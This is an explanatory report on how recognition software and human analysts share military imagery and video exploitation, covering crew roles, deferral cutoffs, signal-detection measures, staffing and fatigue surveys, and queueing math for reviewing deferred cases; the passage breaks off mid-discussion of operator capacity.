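# Analyst workload, sustained attention and alert fatigue in military imagery and video exploitation

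## How analysts and recognition software share the work

Exploitation is the military term for turning collected imagery or video into intelligence. For decades, analysts did this almost entirely by eye, studying satellite photographs or drone video and reporting what they saw to people who could use the information. Recognizers, programs that detect or classify objects in imagery or video, now do part of this work. They can go through far more material than any staff of analysts, but they make mistakes. A common safeguard is to have the program pass doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them.

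That handover is a deferral, and its value depends on the review that follows. The analyst needs to have time to open the case, be alert enough to notice what is in it, and believe that the software's warnings are worth checking. Knowing who does what in an ordinary exploitation crew helps show where these conditions can fail.

### From the camera to the report

Lance Menthe, Amado Cordova and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described that crew in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), after many visits to Air Force ground stations. Their equipment details are now dated, but the division of labor matters more here.

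*Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics* (Paul, Fendley and Gibbs, 2013) describes how a military unit's request for information reaches an analyst. Staff first check whether existing intelligence already answers the request. If not, a collection manager reduces it to standard questions and adds them to the plan for a particular sensor. The analyst who eventually watches the video works from those questions, not from the unit's own wording.

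A team near the area of interest launches, lands and maintains the drone. During the flight, a pilot and a sensor operator control it over a satellite link, often from the other side of the world. The sensor operator points the camera where the commander of the supported ground unit wants it. The Predator and Reaper drones in the RAND study carried cameras that produced 30 frames per second, in color by day and in infrared by day or night. Video at television-like rates such as this is called full-motion video. The cameras' field of view was so narrow that people called it a soda straw.

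The same network carries the video to a ground station, one of a dozen or so sites in the Air Force's Distributed Common Ground System. The crew there fills at least three jobs. One analyst keeps "eyes on" the screen continuously. A tactical communicator exchanges messages with the pilot, the sensor operator and the supported unit. A supervisor oversees both and works under a mission commander, who runs the whole operation. Larger crews add an editor who prepares the written products.

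One analyst watches the video and calls out what is on the screen while a colleague types it into chat. The jobs are separate because nobody can read scrolling text while watching a video closely, and RAND found that analysts commonly took part in a dozen text chat rooms at once. One site, in Kansas, also showed the same feed on a large wall display with a delay of 20 to 30 seconds. When an analyst called out a possible incident, a second analyst could look up and review it on the delayed feed, without using recognition software.

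The analysts' main product is their live conversation with the aircrew and the unit on the ground. The written report is largely a record of what happened during it. If the drone carries weapons, the analysts also have to warn the pilot of civilians near a target before a strike. A correct observation that arrives after the conversation has turned to something else may still improve the report, but it is too late to help the people who needed it.

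### How fast a case loses its value

RAND proposed sorting exploitation by whether it must be done within seconds or minutes, hours or days, or weeks or months. The three main kinds of imagery fit these categories differently.

Live video from a camera with a narrow field of view is among the most urgent material to review. If it shows someone digging beside a road and a convoy is ten minutes away, the sighting is very valuable, but only until the convoy arrives.

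Wide-area video covers much more ground than ordinary drone video, at a slower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, the first wide-area sensor the Air Force put on the Reaper, covered several square kilometers at 2 frames per second. An ordinary drone camera at equivalent resolution covered tens or hundreds of square meters. Gorgon Stare's planned successor, ARGUS, used a 1.8-gigapixel camera to cover more than 100 square kilometers. The full picture was too large to transmit live, so the plan was to send selected windows, ten or more at a time from Gorgon Stare, each about as wide as one ordinary drone feed. A window over a firefight is as urgent as any live video. The rest of the recording stays useful longer, because an analyst can use it days later to trace where a vehicle came from.

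Analysts usually use still images from satellites or high-flying aircraft to answer less urgent questions, such as how many aircraft are at a base or what has changed since the last pass. They can often take hours or days to answer these. But an image of a mobile missile launcher is out of date as soon as the launcher drives away. The deadline depends on the question the analyst is trying to answer, and the type of imagery is only a rough guide to it.

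In 2012 Air Force analysts still watched all incoming drone video as it arrived. RAND expected growing volumes to force a choice about which feeds to watch live and which to record and review later, mostly in fast-forward. Later review is also valuable in itself. *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, a 1999 briefing from what was then the US mapping agency, cites British studies in which live viewing extracted only 30 percent of the intelligence available in the video. Available intelligence is hard to count, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the studies suggest that crews watching live miss some of it.

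A deferred satellite image can often wait in a queue overnight, but a deferred moment of live video usually can't wait that long, and even a ten-minute delay may make it worthless.

### Accept, reject or defer

A typical recognizer gives each object it detects a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1, such as "truck, 0.72". The simplest deferral rule uses two cutoffs. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the program rejects everything below 0.2, accepts everything above 0.9 as a target, and defers the rest to an analyst. The wider the gap between the cutoffs, the higher the deferral rate, which is the share of all cases that go to analysts. If the cutoffs are equal, the program decides every case itself.

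The score may not match the probability that an object is real. Of the objects that a recognizer scores at 0.9, far fewer than nine in ten may be real, especially in weather or terrain unlike its training pictures. Two kinds of error therefore get past a deferral rule. The program may be wrong with a high or very low score, so it never defers the case, or it may fail to detect the object at all, so there is no score to compare with a cutoff. Even good analysts cannot catch these errors by reviewing deferred cases. To find them, someone would have to check a sample of what the program accepted, rejected or passed over.

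The right cutoffs depend on the use. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), points out that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. The same picture could be an easy acceptance for the first purpose and a deferral for the second. Pierson also finds little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations, and argues that organizations without such doctrine fall back on manual review.

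An alert means the program has classified something as a target, while a deferral means it could not determine whether a target was present. The distinction affects what analysts learn from experience. An alert over an empty field is a false alarm, and after enough of them analysts begin to discount the next alert. A deferral that turns out to be an empty field is not the same kind of error, because the program had not reported a target.

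Deferrals and alerts both take up analysts' time, though. If 30 deferrals and 30 alerts arrive in an hour and each takes two minutes to settle, that is two hours of work, enough to occupy two analysts without a pause. The deferral rate alone can therefore understate the load. A developer who lowers the upper cutoff will see fewer deferrals, but if every acceptance triggers an alert that an analyst has to check, the same cases return as alerts and analysts save no time.

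### Hits, misses and false alarms

The standard way to score a human or machine observer is to count four outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 cases, 20 of which contain a real target.

| | Target present (20 cases) | No target (980 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer reports a target | 16 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Observer reports nothing | 4 misses | 931 correct rejections |

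The observer's hit rate was 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and the false-alarm rate was 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Even at these rates, only 16 of the observer's 65 reports were right, about one in four.

The cause is prevalence, the share of cases that contain a real target, which is 2 percent here. If 200 of the 1,000 cases contained targets and the two rates stayed the same, the software would produce 160 hits and 40 false alarms, so four in five reports would be right. A recognizer that performed well on a test set full of targets can therefore seem much less trustworthy on a quiet stretch of road, even though the software hasn't changed.

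Two further measures separate how well an observer sees from how willing the observer is to speak up. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from non-targets. (In medicine the same word means the hit rate, which is something else.) Criterion is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting. The usual model treats the evidence from targets and from non-targets as two normal curves of equal width, and measures sensitivity by the distance between their centers:

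d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the table, d′ is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49. The criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], is about 0.40. A positive value means the observer is cautious.

If the same observer becomes less cautious and accepts a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the hit rate rises to about 89 percent, even though d′ is unchanged and the observer sees no better than before. The observer now finds roughly 18 targets instead of 16, but raises 98 false alarms instead of 49. A falling hit rate among tired or skeptical analysts can therefore come from worse perception or from a stricter criterion, and a rest break that restores perception may do little to change the criterion.

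### Where such software is in use

In 2013, Paul and colleagues reported that analysts spent 80 percent of their time finding items of interest, and that the recognition software of the day produced too many false positives and false negatives. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended software that would steer analysts to the significant frames of a video.

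The Pentagon launched Project Maven, the large US effort to share this work with software, in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. Maven applied deep learning to find and label vehicles, equipment and other objects. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns data from satellites, radars and other sources into intelligence, now has the lead role (Albon, 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). Its director's goals for 2025 included building trust between analysts and their AI systems.

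According to Defense One (2025), Maven analyzes satellite and other data and then alerts analysts. Its main purpose was to find potential targets, but the agency also wanted it to detect anomalies, such as an enemy truck where no one expected one. That would make false alarms harder to count, because analysts can agree that a truck is there and still disagree about whether it was unexpected.

By May 2025, NGA's Maven had 20,000 active users across all the services and combatant commands, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said Army leaders hoped a unit could use it to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, one person working without breaks would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds.

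The use of recognition software has continued to spread. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's version of Maven, has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. NGA also buys detections from outside companies. Maxar (2025), a satellite-imagery company, announced a contract to automatically identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars for the agency at many locations.

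Some of this software sits beside the sensor, both at sea and on drones. Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, describes a small computer between the camera and the crew member that can take control of the sensor, search the scene and issue an alert when it finds something. The company's chief executive told Burgess that the Navy collects far more data than it can look at, and sometimes doesn't collect data for that reason. He has a product to sell, but his account matches what the Air Force studies found.

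It is less clear how much exploitation AI now does than how many people use it. Pierson, whose information is current to January 2026, says US intelligence and defense organizations still rely mainly on analysts to scan images and identify objects by hand. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on’ intelligence* describes AI models as automating large portions of imagery analysis. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and so has reason to stress the gap. But both accounts could be true if software detects objects across much of the imagery and analysts, who are personally accountable for their judgments, go over the same images again. In that case, the software would add to analysts' work before reducing it.

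When recognition software defers a case or raises an alert, a person still has to review it, and that review can fail in three ways. The analyst may never reach the case, or may reach it too late for the answer to matter. The analyst may open it in time but miss what is there through inattention. Or the analyst may dismiss it, having learned from earlier false alarms that such warnings are rarely worth checking.

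## How many analysts there are and how long they work

How many deferred cases a unit can review depends first on how many analysts are on duty, and far fewer are on duty than the unit employs. RAND's 2012 study of Air Force ground stations gives figures for both.

### From the roster to the chair

The Air Force measured its need for drone video in combat air patrols. One patrol kept a drone over an area around the clock, which took several aircraft. RAND listed up to 192 airmen for a single Predator or Reaper patrol. More than half flew, launched or maintained the aircraft. Another 84 worked in exploitation or supported it, and 30 of those were video analysts.

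The 30 analysts worked in shifts. The official crew for one video feed was seven people, though the larger ground stations typically had only three or four. Most of the difference between 30 and seven comes from staffing each seat day and night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 people, even if nobody is ever ill, on leave or in training.

Thirty analysts across seven seats is about 4.3 per seat, barely above that minimum. RAND described 30 as a maximum that already allowed for leave and illness, but the allowance is small. To keep seven seats full, each analyst would have to average 39 hours a week all year. If leave, illness and training took up 15 percent of their time, they would have to average about 46 hours in the weeks they worked.

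Changing the length of a shift doesn't change this total. Four people can cover a seat in 12-hour shifts if each works an average of 3.5 shifts a week, or in eight-hour shifts if each averages 5.25. Either way, each person works 42 hours a week. With shorter shifts, people get fewer days off and the unit has to manage more handovers.

Keeping one extra reviewer on duty at all times for a recognizer's deferred cases likewise means employing four or five more people. A unit with 30 video analysts has to plan its deferral rate around the three to seven who are on duty. In a crew of three, someone has to pause watching, chat or supervision to open a deferred case.

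The number of aircraft is a poor guide to the number of analysts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an Air Force spokesman said a Predator or Reaper patrol needed a total of about 170 people. A Global Hawk patrol needed about 260, including about 160 imagery analysts. The spokesman cautioned against comparing the two directly because the Global Hawk collects much more.

Analysts are also less interchangeable than a headcount implies. *Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), a staff-college paper by an Air Force major, describes analysts who spent over a year learning to read still images and then received only a short certification for video. In theory a mission commander could move them between the two kinds of work during the day, but Hollock writes that this very rarely happened. When still-image analysts have spare time, it may therefore do little to reduce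 a video crew's backlog.

### How 117,000 analysts became a forecast

Wide-area sensors threatened to make these staffing rules absurd. When RAND was writing, the Air Force had fewer than 60 drone video views to watch, one for each patrol. Gorgon Stare would add more, and each ARGUS sensor might add 65. Air Force projections put the total at roughly 3,900 views by 2015. RAND worked out what would happen if every one of them needed the same staff as an ordinary drone feed:

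30 analysts × 3,900 views = 117,000 analysts

That was about a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called the figure a fictitious "scare number" and described two ways to reduce it. Counting the crews that ground stations actually used would cut it by about half, and having each supervisor oversee several crews would cut it further. RAND argued that even half was far too many, so the Air Force would have to stop assigning a fixed crew to every view and decide which views needed someone watching at all.

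A similar figure soon appeared without the warning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, Lt. Gen. Larry James, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, cited a RAND study that found the service would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016. James treated the figure as a forecast and concluded that machines would have to take over the watching, although the calculation was meant to discredit a staffing rule.

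The Air Force did have too few analysts, though the shortage was much smaller. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act*, Air Force Secretary Michael Donley explained why the service planned to stop at 65 drone patrols. Budgets were tightening, and he said the drones were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit." At RAND's maximum of 30 video analysts per patrol, 65 patrols would need 1,950.

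Later figures are closer to that scale. Air Force Times reported that analysts handled 460,000 hours of full-motion video in 2013, equivalent to 52 or 53 cameras running nonstop all year. By 2017, according to Hollock, the entire ground system had 5,400 people at 27 locations, including many who were not video analysts.

### Whether one analyst can watch several screens

One way for a small staff to cover more video is to give each person more to watch. Security companies routinely do this with closed-circuit television, and RAND looked for evidence that the Air Force could do the same. It found surprisingly few rigorous studies. The main ones were British experiments from the early 1970s by A. H. Tickner, E. C. Poulton and colleagues. They followed a series of prison escapes that had led the government to put cameras around prison grounds.

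The researchers staged footage of prisoners doing routine jobs and scattered suspicious incidents through it, such as a prisoner running or paying too much attention to an outside wall. They told the observers about some of the kinds of incident to expect, but not all. Observers pressed a button whenever they thought they had seen one. RAND reports these detection rates:

| Screens watched by one person | Suspicious incidents detected |
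|---|---|
| 1 | All |
| 4 | 83–84 percent |
| 9 | 83–84 percent |
| 16 | 64 percent or less |

Observers were more likely to miss short incidents and those on screens at the edge of the display. The researchers could not explain why observers did no worse with nine screens than with four.

False alarms also increased, by 50 to 300 percent. But observers with four screens had four times as much footage in which to raise one, so false alarms per screen may not have risen. That makes it hard to tell whether dividing attention only lowered the observers' sensitivity or whether they also became stricter about what to report.

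These results help explain why security companies still use banks of screens. If incidents are equally common on every screen, a person watching nine will catch about 7.5 times as many as a person watching one, but will miss about one in six. A company that mainly wants to keep costs down may accept that miss rate, but a drone crew protecting soldiers on a road usually can't. Tickner's group advised using a single picture wherever it was essential to miss nothing, and RAND agreed that the Air Force should keep one analyst watching each feed that needed to be watched live.

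The researchers also varied the length of the session. In one part of the work, observers detected 71 percent of incidents in the first hour and 62 percent in the second. Cutting the session to half an hour brought no measurable benefit. RAND found in a 1996 survey of camera operators in 20 British town centers that they thought 30 to 90 minutes was a reasonable time to watch. Observers with a single screen had caught every incident, so the 71 percent presumably comes from a harder arrangement, and the drop to 62 percent is not a good estimate for an analyst with one feed.

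There are also good reasons not to apply the prison results directly to drone video. The prison cameras showed a small, familiar place from close by, while a moving drone camera films from thousands of feet up and may cover a different district on each flight. The prison footage contained enough incidents to measure detection, whereas Hollock describes drone missions that circle one area for a whole shift without anyone seeing significant activity. These differences mostly make the drone analyst's job harder, so it is probably too optimistic to expect perfect detection on one screen. However, a drone crew can ask the sensor operator for a closer look, which people watching recorded footage could not do.

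The finding most likely to carry over from the experiments is that people miss more when they divide their attention among more screens, though the size of the loss could be quite different. The experiments also do not show what happens when recognition software monitors nine feeds and an analyst opens only the moments it flags. That analyst looks at one picture at a time, and what gets missed depends largely on the software.

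### Long shifts and short sleep

In late 2014, analysts at the Air Force's main intelligence wing were working 12-hour shifts for three or four days at a time, Air Force Times reported. The wing's surgeon, Lt. Col. Cameron Thurman, said the analysts drank so many energy drinks to stay vigilant that they had the worst rate of tooth decay in the Air Force. The wing had by then placed doctors, psychologists and chaplains with its operating groups.

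That step was partly a response to a series of surveys by the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports the 2011 survey, which compared 411 people doing exploitation with 152 technicians who kept the ground stations' systems running and 200 support airmen at the same bases. About 30 percent of the people in the participating units responded.

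About 27 percent of the exploitation staff scored high on emotional exhaustion, a standard measure of feeling drained by work, although the summary table in the same document gives 24 percent. The rate was 11 percent among the technicians and 8 percent among the support airmen. When asked to write down their main sources of stress, the exploitation staff most often named too few people and long hours, including weeks of 50 hours or more. Problems with leadership and management, such as extra duties and inadequate training, came second. The strain of fighting a war by day or night and then going home to a family came third.

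People who watched the most combat on screen also had higher odds of exhaustion. But only about 2 percent of the exploitation staff reached the threshold for symptoms of post-traumatic stress, no more than in the other groups. The exploitation staff felt as effective at their jobs as everyone else did, so exhausted analysts may not tell a supervisor that their work is suffering.

People on evening or night shifts had about twice the odds of high exhaustion that day workers had. The odds were also about twice as high among people working 50 hours or more a week. People who slept four hours or less before work had 5.5 times the odds of those who slept longer, though that estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 11.

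Seven in ten people did not respond, so the overall level of exhaustion is uncertain. Exhausted analysts may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too tired. The difference between the groups is more believable than the level in any one of them, because the researchers recruited all three in the same way. It is hard to tell whether short sleep caused the exhaustion, because exhausted and distressed people also sleep badly.

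The school repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2016. *Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 1,717 active-duty intelligence staff at the ground stations, a response rate of about 33 percent. Sixty-one percent worked shifts and 19 percent worked more than 50 hours a week. Of those who answered the questions on sleep, 63 percent slept six hours or less before work and 48 percent did not feel adequately rested.

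Short sleep was almost as common among the active-duty support staff, at 58 percent, though fewer of them (40 percent) felt poorly rested. Shift work seems to add further difficulties. Among the intelligence staff, 37 percent of shift workers reported difficulty commuting in the past month, compared with 20 percent of those on standard days, and many wrote that it was worse when they worked nights. Shift workers were also more likely to have sought over-the-counter sleep aids (33 percent, compared with 23 percent).

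### Whether shorter shifts help

By the time of the 2016 survey, some analysts had moved from 12-hour shifts to shifts of eight to ten hours. Several wrote that they were sleeping better because of it, and people who did not feel rested often asked for shorter shifts. But these comments were voluntary, and the share of intelligence staff sleeping six hours or less had hardly changed from about 65 percent in the previous survey, in 2013–14. The change in shifts may have been too recent or too small to show up in that figure.

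Studies of people in related jobs provide similar but inconclusive evidence. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) assessed 72 Reaper pilots and sensor operators in a unit that had more missions than its staff could cover. Commanders often waived the limits on flying hours to keep the missions going. The researchers recommended eight-hour shifts, fewer hours per week and more people.

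*Subjective and Objective Sleep and Mood Outcomes* (Soltisz, Nicholas and colleagues, July 2026) covers 50 drone operators who worked eight-hour shifts and 39 Space Force members who alternated between eight and 12 hours. Over six months, the Space Force group reported worsening mental health and more anger. Both groups took longer to fall asleep and spent more of the night awake as the study went on. The groups also differed in job and rank, so shift length may not explain the difference in their results.

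An older survey suggests that workload matters as well as the schedule. *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 people who flew or maintained either Predators or a crewed radar aircraft. Both aircrew and mechanics were more fatigued in the Predator squadron. Average hours of sleep did not correlate with fatigue, and aircrew, who had formal rest rules, were as tired as mechanics. The researchers suspected workload or a shortage of staff. The sleep finding doesn't contradict the 2011 result for analysts who slept four hours or less, since this group averaged 6.6 hours and may have included few people who slept that little.

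The tiredness described above builds up over shifts and weeks. The fall in detection during a single watch is a separate problem with different remedies, and it can affect someone who slept well the night before. If two analysts share a screen and swap every hour, neither has to watch for two hours in a row, which should limit the decline within a watch. But each still spends six hours of a 12-hour shift watching, and if one of them arrived after four hours of sleep, the swaps would not make up for it. That analyst needs more time off, which the unit can provide only if somebody else can take the shift.

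Even the hourly swap depends on staffing. RAND found that ground stations usually assigned two imagery analysts to a feed, although the official standard allowed for up to three. When the second analyst is busy with deferred cases, the first has no one to take over the screen.

The surveys recorded analysts' own reports of how they felt and slept, but did not test how many targets they found. They are good evidence that a large minority of analysts came to work tired. They cannot show how much tiredness worsens an analyst's review of a deferred image, so a planner cannot treat a 27 percent exhaustion rate as a 27 percent loss of review capacity.

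### Claims that AI has shrunk the crew

If recognition software let far fewer people do the same work, much of the staffing problem would disappear. The best-known claim of this kind comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

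Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold reduction in staff. Probasco's study drew on unattributed interviews and observation of one exercise, and it gives no reference or performance measure for the comparison. The exercises ranged from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, and did not involve an enemy trying to hide or months of continuous shifts. It is also unclear whether all 2,000 people in 2003 were doing work that the 20 later did.

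The figure of 20 also counts only the people in the cell. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and developers returned to it in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. A fair count of the labor saved would include some of the people who developed the system.

The claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. In May 2025, Breaking Defense reported, NGA's director said the team had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance. A 2026 report from CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published Probasco's study, says that 20 people accomplished what had "required a team of 2,000," citing only Probasco. The original wording was only that the 2003 cell benefited from that many staff, not that the work required them.

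Even if the comparison is sound, it concerns choosing targets and assigning weapons to them. Much of that work was moving requests and approvals between offices, which software can speed up without recognizing anything in a picture. Maven also highlights images for analysts to review, which could save them search time. But a targeting cell's headcount doesn't show how many drone feeds one video analyst can now cover, or how many deferred cases the analyst can settle in an hour.

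Recent wartime figures measure output rather than staffing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Commanders may well prefer to use efficiency gains to strike more targets rather than to reduce crews. If the same number of people handle ten times as many targets, they have a tenth of the time for each one. They can review targets as carefully as before only if the software has removed nine-tenths of the work of checking a target.

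## How waiting time grows as analysts approach full load

Three analysts who each take two minutes to settle a case could clear 90 cases an hour if they were never idle. They can't keep up if 90 cases arrive each hour, because the cases arrive unevenly. Analysts sit idle when nothing comes in, and they can't recover that time when several cases arrive together. As arrivals approach 90 an hour, the team has less spare time to clear a backlog, and new cases wait longer.

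A deferred case can become worthless if it waits too long. The important measure of a team is therefore its queue capacity, the rate at which it can settle deferred cases while they are still useful. To calculate it, a planner has to decide how long a case stays useful and what share of cases the team must settle in that time. If these three analysts must settle 95 percent of cases within ten minutes, their queue capacity is about 68 cases an hour, roughly three-quarters of the 90 they could clear without a pause.

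### Calculating the wait

Suppose a recognizer examines 600 cases an hour and defers 10 percent of them. The arrival rate is then 60 deferred cases an hour. At two minutes each, they bring 120 minutes of work to three analysts who have 180 minutes between them, so utilization is 67 percent:

utilization = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of analysts

This assumes the analysts have no other duties. An analyst who spends a third of each hour on chat has 40 minutes left for reviews.

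Little's law connects the length of the queue to the wait:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

*Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* (Siew, 2011) gives delay the way factory managers do, as the backlog divided by the output. This relation holds whatever order the analysts work in and however irregularly cases arrive, provided the queue isn't growing over the long run. If 12 cases are waiting and the team settles 80 an hour, a supervisor can expect a new case to wait about nine minutes.

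Predicting the wait before the queue exists takes more work. The usual tool is the Erlang C formula, named after A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who wanted to know how many operators a telephone exchange needed. It applies to several people sharing one queue and opening cases in order of arrival. Let c be the number of analysts, s the review time, and a the arrival rate multiplied by s, which is the number of analysts the work would keep fully busy. The chance that a new case finds everyone occupied is

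P(wait) = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the average wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is

average wait = P(wait) × s ÷ (c − a)

With 60 cases an hour and two-minute reviews, a is 2. B is then (8/6) × 3 = 4, and the other terms add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting is 4/9, and the average wait is 4/9 × 2 minutes, or about 53 seconds.

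The table repeats the calculation for higher deferral rates. The last column counts the cases that the team settles within ten minutes of arrival, including review time.

| Deferral rate | Cases per hour | Utilization | Average wait | Settled within ten minutes, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 60 | 67 percent | 53 seconds | 59 |
| 12 percent | 72 | 80 percent | 2.2 minutes | 66 |
| 13 percent | 78 | 87 percent | 3.8 minutes | 65 |
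| 14 percent | 84 | 93 percent | 8.8 minutes | 50 |
| 14.5 percent | 87 | 97 percent | 19 minutes | 32 |
| 15 percent | 90 | 100 percent | Grows without limit | Falls toward zero |

Once the deferral rate passes about 12 percent, sending analysts more cases reduces the number they settle in time. They work harder, but increasingly on cases that are already stale. A developer who raised the rate from 12 to 14.5 percent as a precaution would halve the number of timely reviews.

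These are long-run averages. At 14.5 percent, a team that started with an empty queue would need more than a day of steady arrivals to get near the 19-minute average. A trial lasting a single shift might therefore show acceptable waits even if the same arrangement would produce unacceptable ones when run around the clock.

Small changes in staffing have large effects near full load because the curve is so steep. A fourth analyst would cut the 19-minute wait to 51 seconds. Sharing a queue also shortens waits. If each of the three analysts had a separate queue and received a third of the cases at the 13 percent rate, the average wait would be 13 minutes instead of 3.8, because one analyst could be idle while another had five cases waiting. Units can't always share a queue, though, since still-image analysts rarely switch to video.

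### Bursts and uneven reviews

The Erlang C formula assumes that cases arrive at random, with a new case equally likely at any moment regardless of when earlier ones came. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. With a two-minute average, about 8 percent of reviews take longer than five minutes. If cases stayed useful for only five minutes, the team couldn't settle 95 percent of them in time, even with no queue.

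Real review times may vary more or less than the Erlang C formula assumes. A standard approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the average of two numbers, one measuring variability in the times between arrivals and the other in review times. Each number is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and equals 1 under the formula's assumptions. If every review took exactly two minutes, the 3.8-minute wait at the 13 percent rate would fall to about 1.9 minutes. If the standard deviation of review times were twice the average, because a few cases needed long investigation, the wait would rise to about 9.5 minutes.

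Random arrivals are the less safe assumption in combat because sightings tend to cluster. If the recognizer can't classify one vehicle in a convoy, it will probably defer the next five as well. Haze over a town affects every detection there.

The mildest case in the table has 60 deferrals an hour. If 40 of them arrive within one 15-minute firefight, the analysts can settle 22 or 23 in that time, which leaves 17 or 18 waiting when the shooting stops. The last of the 40 waits nearly 12 minutes. Over the whole hour, the average wait is about 4.6 minutes instead of 53 seconds, and about a quarter of the cases take more than ten minutes to settle, mostly those from the second half of the firefight. Utilization for the hour is still 67 percent, so a planner who looked only at the hourly figure would miss these delays.

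For live video, the arrival rate during the busiest quarter of an hour is the one that matters. For satellite images due the next morning, the daily average is good enough, and a team can run close to full load.

### Cases that expire and cases that jump the queue

A queue of perishable cases doesn't grow forever, because the oldest cases lose their value and drop out. Queueing theorists call it reneging when customers give up and leave, and the mathematics is much the same for a sighting that expires. If the recognizer defers 120 cases an hour to a team that can clear 90, at least 30 an hour will go unreviewed.

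Analysts who open every case in order, including the expired ones, spend time on worthless cases while fresh ones expire, which lowers the figures in the last column of the table. Discarding expired cases automatically would free that time for others, but it can also make a failing system appear to work well. If the system discards unopened cases after ten minutes, the average wait for the cases analysts do open will always be under ten minutes, however overloaded the analysts are, so a supervisor also needs a count of the expired cases.

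Someone also has to decide how to treat an expired deferral, because neither the recognizer nor an analyst has resolved the case. If the case disappears from the screen, the effect is the same as a rejection, although nobody decided to reject it.

Changing the order of work shortens the wait for some cases and lengthens it for others, but it doesn't add capacity. Suppose a quarter of the cases at the 13 percent rate are urgent and analysts always open those first, without interrupting a review already under way. Urgent cases then wait an average of 39 seconds and the others 4.8 minutes. The overall average is still 3.8 minutes. This works only while urgent cases are a minority, because if staff mark everything urgent, analysts will again open cases in the order they arrive.

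Priority is better based on how soon a convoy will reach the spot, or whether troops are already there, though someone has to supply that information. The recognizer's confidence score is a poor guide, since the program deferred these cases because it couldn't resolve them.

Analysts could also open the newest case first. At the 14.5 percent rate, they would open about 43 percent of cases within ten minutes in first-come order and about 88 percent in newest-first order. The average wait is 19 minutes either way, because newest-first order may leave a few cases waiting for hours. That may suit live video, where an hour-old sighting has usually lost its value, but it would be a bad rule for still images that the team must eventually get through.

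### Whether busy analysts slow down

These figures hold only if people work at the same average speed however busy they are. At the 13 percent rate, if the average review took only 15 seconds longer, the wait would rise from 3.8 minutes to about 29 minutes. If it took 20 seconds longer, the team could no longer keep up.

The main research on this question concerns people who supervise drones, and much of it comes from Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues. They measured utilization as the share of time an operator was actively engaged in a task. Cummings and Mitchell wrote in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) that several studies had found significantly worse performance above 70 percent utilization. For the three analysts in the example, 70 percent utilization would mean 63 cases an hour, or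 a deferral rate of 10.5 percent.

The number has since become a common rule of thumb, but it is applied more broadly than the evidence supports. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, attributes it to a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers, a 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction, and an experiment that Cummings and a colleague published in 2007. In the experiment, Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and performed significantly worse with 16. Three levels of difficulty can show that performance falls at some point, but not that it starts to fall at 70 percent rather than 60 or 80. Reviewing a doubtful image is also a different job from rerouting missiles. There is good evidence that very busy operators do worse, but not for the exact level at which the decline begins, at least for analysts.

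Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment points to a delay that the Erlang C formula leaves out. Each participant supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses, and stepped in when a plan had to change. A drone that needed help might wait because the operator was dealing with another one, which is ordinary queueing. It might also wait because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. The researchers added both delays to a formula for the number of vehicles one person can manage:

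number of vehicles = time a vehicle can run alone ÷ (time to deal with it + waiting time) + 1
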